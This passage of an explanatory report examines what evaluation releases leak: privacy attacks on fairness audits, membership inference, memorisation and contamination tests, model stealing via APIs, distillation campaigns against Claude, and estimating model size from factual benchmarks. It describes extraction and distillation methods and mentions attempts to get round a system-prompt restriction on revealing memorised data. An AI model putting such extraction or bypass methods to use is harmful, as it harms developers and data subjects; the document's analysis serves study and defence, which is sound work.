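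Hamman and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard set of records for predicting income, using only the records of White and Black people (10.4% were Black). They trained one model and made the others by adding small random amounts to its outputs. The 40 models in the smaller test averaged 86% accuracy, so none would have looked suspicious. They also tested a defence that adds differentially private noise to the reported gaps.

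| People | Queries | Noise | Race recovered | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | None | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | $\varepsilon=10$ | 49% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 40 | $\varepsilon=5$ | 55% | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 400 | None | 100% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 400 | $\varepsilon=10$ | 52% | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 400 | $\varepsilon=5$ | 52% | 0.140 |

The recovery figures give both races equal weight, so random guessing would score 50%. The noise stopped the attack, but at $\varepsilon=5$ with 1,000 people it also made the audit unreliable. The average error was larger than the 0.10 gap that would result if a lender approved 60% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The results for $\varepsilon=10$ look better, especially with 100 people, but that guarantee is loose enough to allow a great deal of leakage in principle, and the experiment only shows that this particular attack failed.

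The attack also works only if the developers know which people are in the compliance team's test data and what each model decided about them. A compliance team could test on different people, but Hamman and colleagues warn that another test set might be less representative of the applicants.

### Was this person in the dataset?

A log-loss score can also reveal which records were in a model's training data. Aggarwal and colleagues' 2020 paper discusses an open-source tool for measuring how much a model leaks about its training set. The tester guesses which records the model was trained on, and the tool reports the log loss of the guesses. Someone who submits the prime-number probabilities as guesses can work out every record's membership from one score, if it has enough digits, without querying the model. Aggarwal and colleagues note that this works even on a model that has memorised nothing,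 because the leak comes from the tool.

Attackers usually need to query the model. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) explain in *Survey*, a review of leakage from trained models, that most membership inference relies on the model's response to the record in question, such as how confident its prediction is. But averages published about a dataset can also reveal its members, as in a classic case from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. They were thinking of forensic samples, but a medical study that publishes how common each genetic variant is among its participants is in effect publishing a mixture of their DNA.

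A simplified calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose a study of $n$ people publishes the frequency of a variant at each of $d$ independent positions in the genome, and an observer has one person's DNA. If that person took part, their DNA shifted each published frequency towards their own variant by about $1/n$. This shift is too small to detect at a single position, because random differences between the participants and the wider population are around $1/\sqrt n$. Over all the positions, the shifts add up to $d/n$, while the random differences partly cancel and add up to only about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 1,000 people and 100,000 positions, the total shift is 100 and the total random difference is about 10, so the observer can be nearly certain whether the person took part. With 20 positions, the totals are 0.02 and 0.14, so the observer learns almost nothing.

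In what *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020) calls a tracing attack, the attacker has one person's data and must decide whether that person was in the sample or is a fresh draw from the same population. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues made the attack robust to very general kinds of noise and removed the need for detailed knowledge of the population, according to a later version of the 2013 paper *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*.

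*The Price of Selection in Differential Privacy* (2017) proves that a release that allows successful tracing can't be differentially private with a small $\varepsilon$. Suppose a tracer wrongly flags an outsider 1% of the time and has a 99% chance of flagging at least 90% of the members. By the paper's formula, $\varepsilon$ must then be at least about 4.5.

### A model's loss on a named text

A benchmark table is of little use to an observer for tracing. Model M's 20 accuracies are far fewer than 100,000 frequencies, and its training set might contain billions of documents. The accuracies also aren't averages over those documents. The model's average loss on a particular text or collection, such as a newspaper's archive, would be more useful.

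Training on a text generally lowers the model's loss on it, so a low loss is some evidence that the model was trained on that text. But it is hard to know what the loss would have been without the training. Suppose Model M has a log-perplexity of 1.9 on one newspaper's archive and 2.1 on a rival's. Its developer may have trained it on the first archive and not the second, or the first newspaper may print more share prices, match reports and agency stories that also appear on hundreds of other sites.

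*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can be badly misleading. In its example, an auditor has books published before 2020, known to be in the training data, and books published after 2023, known not to be. The two groups differ visibly in vocabulary and topics. An auditor who guesses membership from those differences will do very well, and may conclude that the model leaks its training data even if its output has nothing to do with that data. The paper corrects for this by estimating how likely each text is to be a member from its content alone, then discounting guesses that the content already explains. The correction loses its power if the two groups barely overlap in content.

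Random selection would avoid the problem. A newspaper could withhold a random half of its articles from the web and later ask for the model's average loss on each half. If the loss is clearly lower on the half that was online, the difference can't come from style or subject matter.

A developer who publishes a model's accuracy on both training and test data also gives attackers an idea of how easy membership inference will be. Jegorova and colleagues report that attacks on some classifiers were correct more than 70% of the time when training accuracy was over 12 points higher than test accuracy, and up to 100% of the time when the gap was over 25 points. A small gap isn't proof of safety, because models that generalise well can still memorise particular records.

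### What a correlation can show about memory

A single correlation can be strong evidence that a model has memorised a set of numbers. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) asked nine language models for the US stock market's monthly return above the interest rate on Treasury bills, and gave them only the date and the name of the series. The series comes from the Fama–French factors, a public library of financial data. Over three runs, the answers from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.97 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Five other models had correlations between −0.32 and 0.65, and one refused every question.

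A model can't work out the return for March 2020 from the date, so the high correlations must come from memory. In support of this, Opus came within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual value 60% of the time on the market series, while no model did so more than 15% of the time on the library's five other series. Kotawala also asked about factors that don't exist. The Anthropic models refused all 180 of these questions, but the models from other companies gave a number for 295 out of 300, so a plausible number alone isn't evidence that a model remembers the data.

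Another check is weaker than it sounds because it rests on few data points. For 14 recent months near or after the likely end of the training data, Opus answered only eight questions (57%) and Sonnet three (21%), one per month, yet their answers had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true values. With only three points, a correlation that high can easily occur by chance.

It is also unclear whether the models memorised the Fama–French market series itself or only S&P 500 returns. The market series has a correlation of 0.99 with the return on the S&P 500, the best-known US share index, and Opus came within a quarter point of the S&P 500 return in all 40 months tested. A model that had learned only the S&P 500 figures, perhaps from news reports, could score about 0.99 on the Fama–French series without having seen it. Opus's poor recall of the other five series also suggests that it didn't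 learn the market series from the library, which publishes all six.

A model can also appear skilled because it remembers the data. Kotawala asked Sonnet to rate the mood of the stock market in each month, again from the date alone. The ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with actual returns, but this fell to 0.02 after Kotawala controlled for the returns Sonnet recalled.

### Reading contamination from benchmark scores

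Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's questions or answers. An observer can look for it by comparing scores on old questions with scores on new ones. Suppose Model M gets 80% on 500 questions that were online before its training and 70% on 500 written afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce a 10-point difference, but the new questions might be harder. If an older model, trained before either set was published, gets 60% on both, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and contamination becomes the most likely explanation for Model M's drop.

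The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence. Kotawala trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on an invented monthly series and varied how often each value appeared in the training text. One test asked the model for the value, and another checked whether it gave the true value a higher probability than the alternatives. When each value appeared five times, the model's answers barely correlated with the true values, but it ranked the true value first 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model had not been trained on the series.

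A developer can also hide memorised data without removing it, by adding a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) that discourages the model from revealing the data. In Kotawala's tests on Opus and Sonnet, one such line blocked 479 of 480 attempts to get round it. Each attempt was a single message, so more persistent attacks might do better.

### A source, a record or the text itself

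A newspaper in a dispute with Model M's developer might want to show that the developer trained on the newspaper's archive, that the training data included one particular article, or that the model can reproduce that article. Each claim needs different evidence, though people often treat them as the same finding.

Aggregates can support the claim about the archive if there is a fair comparison, such as the randomly withheld half. Even then, they show that the model learned from the articles but not where the developer got them. The developer may have used copies from other sites, just as Opus may have learned the market's returns from news reports.

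The average loss over the archive reveals almost nothing about any one article. Suppose the archive has 10,000 articles of equal length, and training on one of them cut the model's loss on it from 2.0 to 0.5. The archive's average would fall by 0.00015, too little to see if the developer reports two decimal places. To tell whether the model was trained on that article, the newspaper would need the article's own loss and a good estimate of what it would have been without that training. The newspaper could get the article's loss by differencing if the developer reported precise averages over the archive with and without it.

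An unknown article cannot be reconstructed from an average loss like this, because far too many texts share the same value. A loss between 0 and 3 with four decimal places can take 30,000 values, while there are roughly $10^{1129}$ texts about as likely as a 1,300-token article with a log-perplexity of 2. The loss can help the newspaper check an article it already has, but the newspaper needs Model M's outputs to show that the model can reproduce the text.

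## Can a model be copied from its evaluation results?

Nobody can rebuild a large model from a table of benchmark scores, because the table contains far too little information. One bit is enough to settle one yes-or-no question. A score on $n$ questions can take $n+1$ values, from none right to all right, so it carries at most

$$\log_2(n+1)$$

bits. For 500 questions that is just under 9, which gives a limit of about 180 bits for Model M's 20 scores. The table below compares this with the more detailed releases and with the weights. It assumes that a full answer is 500 tokens long and that the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

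| Item | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| 20 accuracies | At most 180 |
| 10,000 right-or-wrong marks | At most 10,000 |
| 10,000 full answers | At most 83 million |
| One trillion 16-bit weights | 16 trillion |

The weights take up about 90 billion times as many bits as the scores could carry. In practice the scores carry even less information. For example, a reader who already expects Model M to score between 65% and 75% on a benchmark learns at most 5.7 bits from the exact figure.

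The limit on copying follows from counting guesses. If a release can take $K$ different values, an observer can prepare at most $K$ different guesses, one for each value. So for any secret,

$$P(\text{right guess with the release})\;\le\;K\times P(\text{right guess without it})$$

For Model M's table, $K$ is about $10^{54}$, which is far smaller than the number of ways to set a trillion 16-bit weights, about $10^{4.8\text{ trillion}}$. Even if only one bit in a thousand affected the model's behaviour, there would still be $10^{4.8\text{ billion}}$ possibilities.

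The inequality doesn't protect a secret that is already easy to guess. If Model M could have one of five sizes, all equally likely, a random guess is right 20% of the time. Multiplying 20% by $10^{54}$ gives a number far above 100%, so the inequality sets no limit. Whether scores reveal a model's size depends on how closely the two are related, which can't be determined by counting.

An observer who already has a similar model also needs fewer bits to copy Model M. Suppose a company has renamed one of 1,000 open models and sells it as its own Model M. Ten bits are enough to identify the original, so an observer might find the match from the table and then download every weight. If the company had also fine-tuned the open model by adding 10 million weights, those would contain 160 million bits, far more than the table contains.

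Very small models are another exception. A credit-scoring formula with 20 weights of 8 bits each contains 160 bits, so 20 accuracies could in principle be enough to identify it.

A competitor could train many candidate models and keep the one whose scores are closest to those in Model M's table. But it would be choosing among models it already knew how to build, and two models with the same score can still give different answers. If each gets 350 of 500 questions right, they can differ on as many as 300. So a competitor can't copy a large model from a fixed public table, or from per-question results.

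### Copying from detailed outputs

Researchers have copied models, or parts of them, from outputs much richer than scores. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), with models hosted by Amazon and by a company called BigML. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a formula that turns $d$ features of an input into a probability $p$:

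$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

Each query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, in thousands of dollars. It gives an applicant with an income of 30 a probability of 0.5, and one with an income of 40 a probability of 0.731. The left-hand side of the equation is 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, so $w$ is 0.1 and $b$ is −3. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that harmful attacks are still possible when a model returns only its decisions, without the probabilities.

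Language models have far too many weights for this, but an attacker can exploit the last layer to find a model's hidden dimension, $h$. Before choosing a token, the model computes a list of $h$ numbers, and the last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a hidden dimension of 2, each output would contain 50,000 scores, but every output would be a combination of the same two lists. Any two outputs that weren't multiples of each other would therefore be enough to construct all the others. For a real model, an attacker collects outputs until each new one is a combination of those already collected. The number of outputs needed to construct all the rest is the hidden dimension.

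In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this weakness to recover the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the same weakness to estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

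The last layer is a small part of a large model. If Model M had a hidden dimension of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 200,000, its last layer would hold 3.3 billion weights, or a third of one percent of the total. The attack also needs precise probabilities for many tokens, which a table of accuracies doesn't contain.

Some commercial models return detailed outputs by design, such as embedding models, which turn a text into a vector so that software can search for similar texts. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) trained copies of two of these, from OpenAI and Cohere, to produce the same vectors as the originals. Generating the training data cost about $88 for the OpenAI model and $68 for Cohere's. The Cohere model was easier to copy into BERT, an older open model, probably because Cohere had started from a version of BERT itself. Outsiders could guess this from the model's tokenizer, the program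 that splits text into tokens, which Cohere had made public. So knowing which model a company started from, which might take only a few bits to state, can make the rest of its model easier to copy.

### Distillation

Competitors can copy a large language model without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) later reported larger campaigns.

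| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
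| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

Even the largest campaign probably collected less information than a trillion weights contain. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they contained at most 2.5 trillion bits, compared with 16 trillion for Model M. Distillation still works because the student model has already learned language and many facts from its own training, so it mainly needs examples of how a stronger model works through hard problems. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts.

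It is less clear how much the students gained. Anthropic's figures measure only traffic, and the company has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these firms and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), do support its position in a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The Interconnects commentary *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, arguing that the benefits are very uneven, with large gains in areas where the student's developer has no full training pipeline, and that most distillation is a fairly benign use of a model to process existing data. Anthropic's account of Zhipu partly fits this. Most of the exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up data, but the data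 was reasoning that Zhipu had taken from Claude.

Distillers need extensive access to a model. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut data harvesting by 90 to 99 percent. An evaluation release with full outputs would give distillers some data, but little compared with the campaigns in the table. Model M's 10,000 answers are a fifteenth the size of the smallest campaign, and many benchmark answers are only a few words long.

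In one of its methods, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, using it as a reward model, a source of feedback for training another model. Each grade was only a few bits, almost as short as a benchmark score, but the grades were worth collecting because DeepSeek could choose what Claude graded.

### When the auditor chooses the test

An auditor who can choose the test is in a similar position, even if the developer returns only accuracies. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer key $y$ and the model's prediction $\hat y$ agree:

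$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[y_i=\hat y_i]$$

The formula gives the same score if the predictions and the answer key are swapped. Contestants in machine-learning competitions can use the scores on their own predictions to work out the key, and an auditor who has the key can work out a model's predictions in the same way.

Suppose the developer of Model M refuses to score fewer than three questions at a time. The auditor has four questions and wants to know which ones Model M gets right. It requests scores for three overlapping subsets:

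| Subset | Number right |
|---|---|
| Questions 1, 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Questions 1, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| Questions 2, 3 and 4 | 2 |

The top two subsets differ only in that one contains question 2 and the other question 3. The scores differ by one, so Model M got question 2 right and question 3 wrong. The last subset has two right answers, which must be questions 2 and 4. Those are also the two right answers in the top subset, so Model M got question 1 wrong.

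These three subsets work for every possible pattern of marks. If the top two scores had been equal, questions 2 and 3 would have had the same mark and together added 0 or 2 to the last score. An odd last score would then mean question 4 was right, and an even one would mean it was wrong.

In the example above, three scores are enough to work out four marks, and the number of marks recovered per score grows with the number of questions. Mathematicians studying how to find counterfeit coins by weighing them worked out the general scheme in the 1960s. It recovers $k\,2^{k-1}$ marks from $2^k-1$ scores. Setting $k=2$ gives the example, and $k=11$ gives 11,264 marks from 2,047 scores, more than enough for all 10,000 of Model M's marks. The auditor can choose every subset before seeing any scores.

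Insisting on the same 500 questions every time doesn't protect a developer if the auditor supplies the answer key. Suppose the auditor changes the key for question 212 from A to B and changes nothing else. If the score rises, Model M answered B. If it falls, Model M answered A, and if it stays the same, the answer was C or D. The auditor learns more about the answer this way than from a right-or-wrong mark, which would show only whether the answer matched the real key.

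### What averages can teach

An auditor who recovers answers one at a time gets ordinary black-box access, but more slowly. A separate branch of theory deals with what someone can learn from averages without recovering any individual answer.

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1993) introduced the statistical query model, in which a learner must find an unknown rule without seeing labelled examples. The learner can query the average, over a fixed population, of any quantity that depends on an input and its label, and it receives the answer to within some tolerance. One such average is how often the learner's own rule agrees with the unknown one, which is an accuracy score. Many standard learning methods can run on these queries because they need examples only to estimate averages. Gradient descent, for example, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts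 each weight according to an average over the data.

Parity functions are the classic exception. Each input is a row of on-off switches, and the function outputs 1 if an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on, and 0 otherwise. With 100 switches, there are $2^{100}$ possible groups, or about $10^{30}$.

An auditor can learn this rule quickly from individual examples. If the auditor can choose the inputs, 100 queries are enough, because turning on one switch at a time shows whether that switch is in the group. Random examples are nearly as good, because each one gives a linear equation in the 100 unknowns.

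Averages are almost useless, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the learner guesses a group and asks how accurate the guess is, the answer is 50% unless the guess is exactly right. A guess that is wrong about one switch scores the same as a guess that is wrong about 50, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer. If each accuracy can be off by one percentage point, even a cleverer query can test for at most 2,500 of the possible groups, so the learner might need about $5\times10^{26}$ queries.

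The result depends on the tolerance and on the fixed population. An auditor who can get exact scores on small sets they choose can recover individual labels, which makes the parity function easy to learn again. Real models also aren't parity functions, so the theorem doesn't prove that Model M can't be copied by someone who can get unlimited averages. But imitating gradient descent in the obvious way would take one average per weight, or a trillion queries for each training step.

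In learning from label proportions, the learner has groups of inputs, called bags, and knows what share of each bag has a certain label. It can't choose the bags or ask for other averages. Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues gave an early method in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (2009). The labels can be a model's own answers. If the answer key for a bag of yes-or-no questions is "yes" throughout, the model's accuracy is the share of those questions it answered "yes".

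The labels can also be right-or-wrong marks. Suppose Model M gets 82% on a benchmark with 400 arithmetic questions and 100 law questions, and 58% on one with 100 arithmetic questions and 400 law questions. If its accuracy $a$ on arithmetic and $l$ on law are the same in both, then

$$0.8a+0.2l=0.82,\qquad 0.2a+0.8l=0.58$$

and the only solution is 90% on arithmetic and 50% on law. Neither score shows this alone. If the two benchmarks had contained the same mixture of subjects, the second equation would have added nothing. A reader of Model M's table has 20 such equations, which can determine at most 20 unknowns. That might be enough for a rough profile of the model's strengths, but it is a long way from a copy.

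### Measuring a property without learning the model

Auditors often want only one number, such as the statistical parity gap, which is the difference between a lender's approval rates for men and women. If measuring that gap took as many queries as learning the whole model, any audit that measured it would also let the auditor copy the model.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, found that it can take far fewer. Random sampling measures the difference to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, however complicated the model is. For an error of five percentage points that is about 400, give or take a constant factor. They also worked out the cost for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and approve anyone above a threshold. When the features in each group follow a normal distribution, the best possible method needs about

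$$\min\left(d,\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10,000 features, the auditor can stop after about 400 queries, long before it could learn the model. With 20 features, the cheapest method uses around 20 queries, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, and essentially works out the classifier's weights. So auditing a small model efficiently can amount to copying it.

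*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive auditing on language models. It measured the gap between two groups in AUC, a ranking score used in some machine-learning contests. The method trains two stand-in models that both fit the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the inputs where their outputs differ most, and repeats both steps until the range between the two gaps is narrow.

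On a model for detecting toxic comments, the method needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true difference, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling, which draws a set share from each group. The stand-ins needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to mimic the audited model reliably, so the auditor had its measurement well before it had a good copy. However, the researchers had deliberately trained a large bias into that model. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the gap narrowed, with 148 queries for the method and 212 for stratified sampling.

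All of this assumes that the company keeps using the model it showed the auditor. It could instead switch to a more profitable model that repeats every answer the auditor has on file, so rechecking those answers would reveal nothing. Yan and Zhang showed that ruling this out can take far more queries than measuring the original model's approval rate. In their example, the company can use any rule to approve or reject a group of $n$ applicants. The auditor can measure the approval rate to within 25 percentage points with a handful of random queries. But an auditor who has checked only half of the group can't exclude a later change of 50 points, because the company could reverse its decisions on the other half.

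Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room the company has. Let $N$ be the number of decisions it would reverse to make the gap as large as possible, $B$ the number the auditor has checked, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. If the company can use any rule it likes, it can always increase the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

as long as $B$ is smaller than $N$. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. To favour men as much as possible, it would approve the other 200 men and reject the 250 women, so $N$ is 450. An auditor who checks 100 of these decisions leaves room for an increase of 70 points, to a gap of 80. To rule out any increase, the auditor has to check all 450, and it then holds nearly half of the model's decisions about these applicants. In experiments with logistic regression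 and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found less manipulation than the formula allows, since those models can't fit every pattern.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the company's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries protects against a switch of models better than random sampling. This is consistent with the large savings in the toxic-comment experiment, where the model stayed the same throughout. An auditor can measure a fixed model from few answers, which reveal little else about it. A guarantee that survives a change of model may require so many answers that the auditor becomes a security risk to the developer.

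### The cost of copying through an audit

A lender with a 20-feature model should assume that an adaptive auditor can copy it. A few hundred or a few thousand of the model's decisions would probably be enough for a good imitation, and the auditor can work out those decisions from the model's accuracies on overlapping subsets.

Copying Model M this way would be very slow, and buying its answers through the API would be far easier. Suppose a competitor posing as an auditor wants to match DeepSeek's smaller campaign of 150,000 exchanges, with answers of 500 tokens each. Suppose also that it has a good model of its own, which predicts Model M's answers with a log-perplexity of 1. It would then need only about 1.4 more bits per token, or 108 million bits in total. At 9 bits per score, that would take at least 12 million scores, and Model M would have to answer 500 questions for each one.

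Even a generous limit on the number of scores would therefore protect Model M from being copied. Protecting its individual answers would take a much stricter limit, because 2,047 well-chosen scores are enough to reveal all 10,000 marks.

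## Can benchmark scores reveal how large a model is?

To estimate a model's size from its scores, an observer needs a benchmark whose scores depend mainly on size. Tests of obscure facts come closest. A model can't work out what year a small museum opened, so it can answer reliably only if it has stored the year in its weights.

Suppose the museum could have opened in any of the last 500 years. Singling out one of them takes about 9 bits. If a model knows $F$ facts of $b$ bits each, and each parameter can hold at most $c$ bits, then its parameter count $N$ must satisfy

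$$N\ge\frac{F\,b}{c}$$

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites measurements that models store about 2 bits or about 3.6 bits per parameter, and uses a range of 2 to 4. A billion facts like the museum's opening year would therefore need at least 2.25 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or 4.5 billion at 2 bits. These figures are only minimums, because a large model might know few facts, for example if its developer trained it mostly on code.

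No observer can count everything a model knows, and a benchmark samples so little of it that the formula is almost useless. The answers to 1,400 such questions contain 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. Researchers instead test many open models of known size and fit a line showing how accuracy rises with size. They then use the line to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. This statistical estimate can be too high or too low.

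### Why reasoning scores mislead

Reasoning takes up less space than facts, since a model that has learned how to solve one kind of equation can solve every equation of that kind. Developers also keep finding ways to train such skills into smaller models. In August, Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on a composite index of general ability, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 63 times as many parameters (1.7 trillion).

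R-bloggers' *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?* (2025) plotted open models' benchmark scores against their sizes and found a clear relationship on most of the tests. But models that reason before answering also scored higher, so a good score could come from either size or reasoning.

The relationship between size and score also changes quickly. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month for open models of a given size. An observer who fitted the relationship to last year's models would therefore overestimate the size of a new one.

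Factual recall has barely improved in this way. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One published estimate of general progress is that ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If factual recall had kept pace, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. This is the best evidence that facts are a better guide to size than reasoning. Two outside researchers reran an earlier version of the analysis under several other assumptions and also found no meaningful improvement over time.

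### Li's 1,400 questions

Li's test has seven tiers of 200 questions each. The smallest of six "landmark" models to answer a question correctly determines its tier.

| Tier | Smallest landmark to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When did Hunan Normal University open? |
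| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When did Lawrence Heritage State Park open? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | When did settlers found the town of Eliot, Maine? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size secret) | When did the Museu da Misericórdia open? |
| 7 | None | Which country is Tadekho Hill in? |

Most of the questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer science researchers. The researcher questions ask for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or co-author. These make up 259 of the 600 hardest questions, so a model trained on more computer science papers could look larger than it is.

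In the current version, a model's accuracy $A$ is the average of its scores on the seven tiers, after Li removed 89 faulty questions. Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With $N$ in billions,

$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10}N + 0.242$$

Making a model ten times larger adds 15.9 percentage points to its accuracy. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R-squared of 0.910). The relationship is close to a straight line because models go from mostly wrong to mostly right on each tier over a different range of sizes, so the average rises steadily.

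To estimate a closed model's size, an observer turns the formula around:

$$N = 10^{(A-0.242)/0.159}$$

A typical model with one trillion parameters, like Model M, would score about 71.9%. One extra percentage point multiplies the size estimate by $10^{0.01/0.159}$, or 1.16, and five extra points would roughly double it.

Li tested the method by leaving out one open model at a time, refitting the line and predicting the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For Model M, it would run from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion parameters. Li reports that this is wider than the uncertainty in estimates based on a model's price and speed.

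Some of the errors were much larger. The estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. The estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Scout was 18 billion, though the model has 109 billion.

The method may also look more accurate on open models than it would be on closed ones. Li left out models that refused an extreme number of questions or that later training had damaged. An observer may not know whether a closed model belongs in that group. Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions on which larger models do better. Leaving one model out of the fit doesn't correct for this, because the questions stay the same.

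Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the estimate also depends on whether size means total parameters or only these active ones. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained only 41%. Li's test is therefore better at estimating a model's total parameters than its active parameters, which matter more for the cost of running it.

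### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Li's first version, in April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. After the figure spread widely online, the two outside researchers checked the code and the questions.

The scoring included an undisclosed step. The first version gave one mark for a right answer and took one away for a wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a hard tier. The code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it did not.

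This change made the estimates for the best models much larger. Small models tend to guess on hard questions, so the change mostly raised their scores and made the line flatter. In Li's later data, with the same penalty, accuracy rises by 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in size if negative scores are set to zero, and by 29.5 points if they aren't. If a model scores 10 points more than either line predicts for one trillion parameters, the flatter line would put its size at about 4.0 trillion and the steeper one at about 2.2 trillion.

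The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (about 9%) as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists concerned someone who shared a name with another researcher. After correcting both problems, they estimated that GPT-5.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They took the change as evidence that the method was unreliable, and didn't claim that 1.5 trillion was the model's real size. Allowing negative scores also made the line fit the open models less well, reducing its R-squared from 0.917 to 0.815.

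Li accepted the criticism and recalculated the estimate under different penalties, with and without negative scores, and with either all the open models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The results for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that the paper should have given a range.

The revised paper has no penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative.

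| Calculation | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Outside researchers' correction | 1.5 trillion | 256 billion to 8.3 trillion |
| Li's revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Removing the penalty leaves a researcher fewer choices to adjust, but it doesn't show that 4.7 trillion is closer to the truth. With negative scores raised to zero, the line fit the open models about equally well under every penalty Li tried (R-squared between 0.91 and 0.94), so the fit can't show which penalty is right. Yet moving from no penalty to the heaviest one reduced the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion and raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion.

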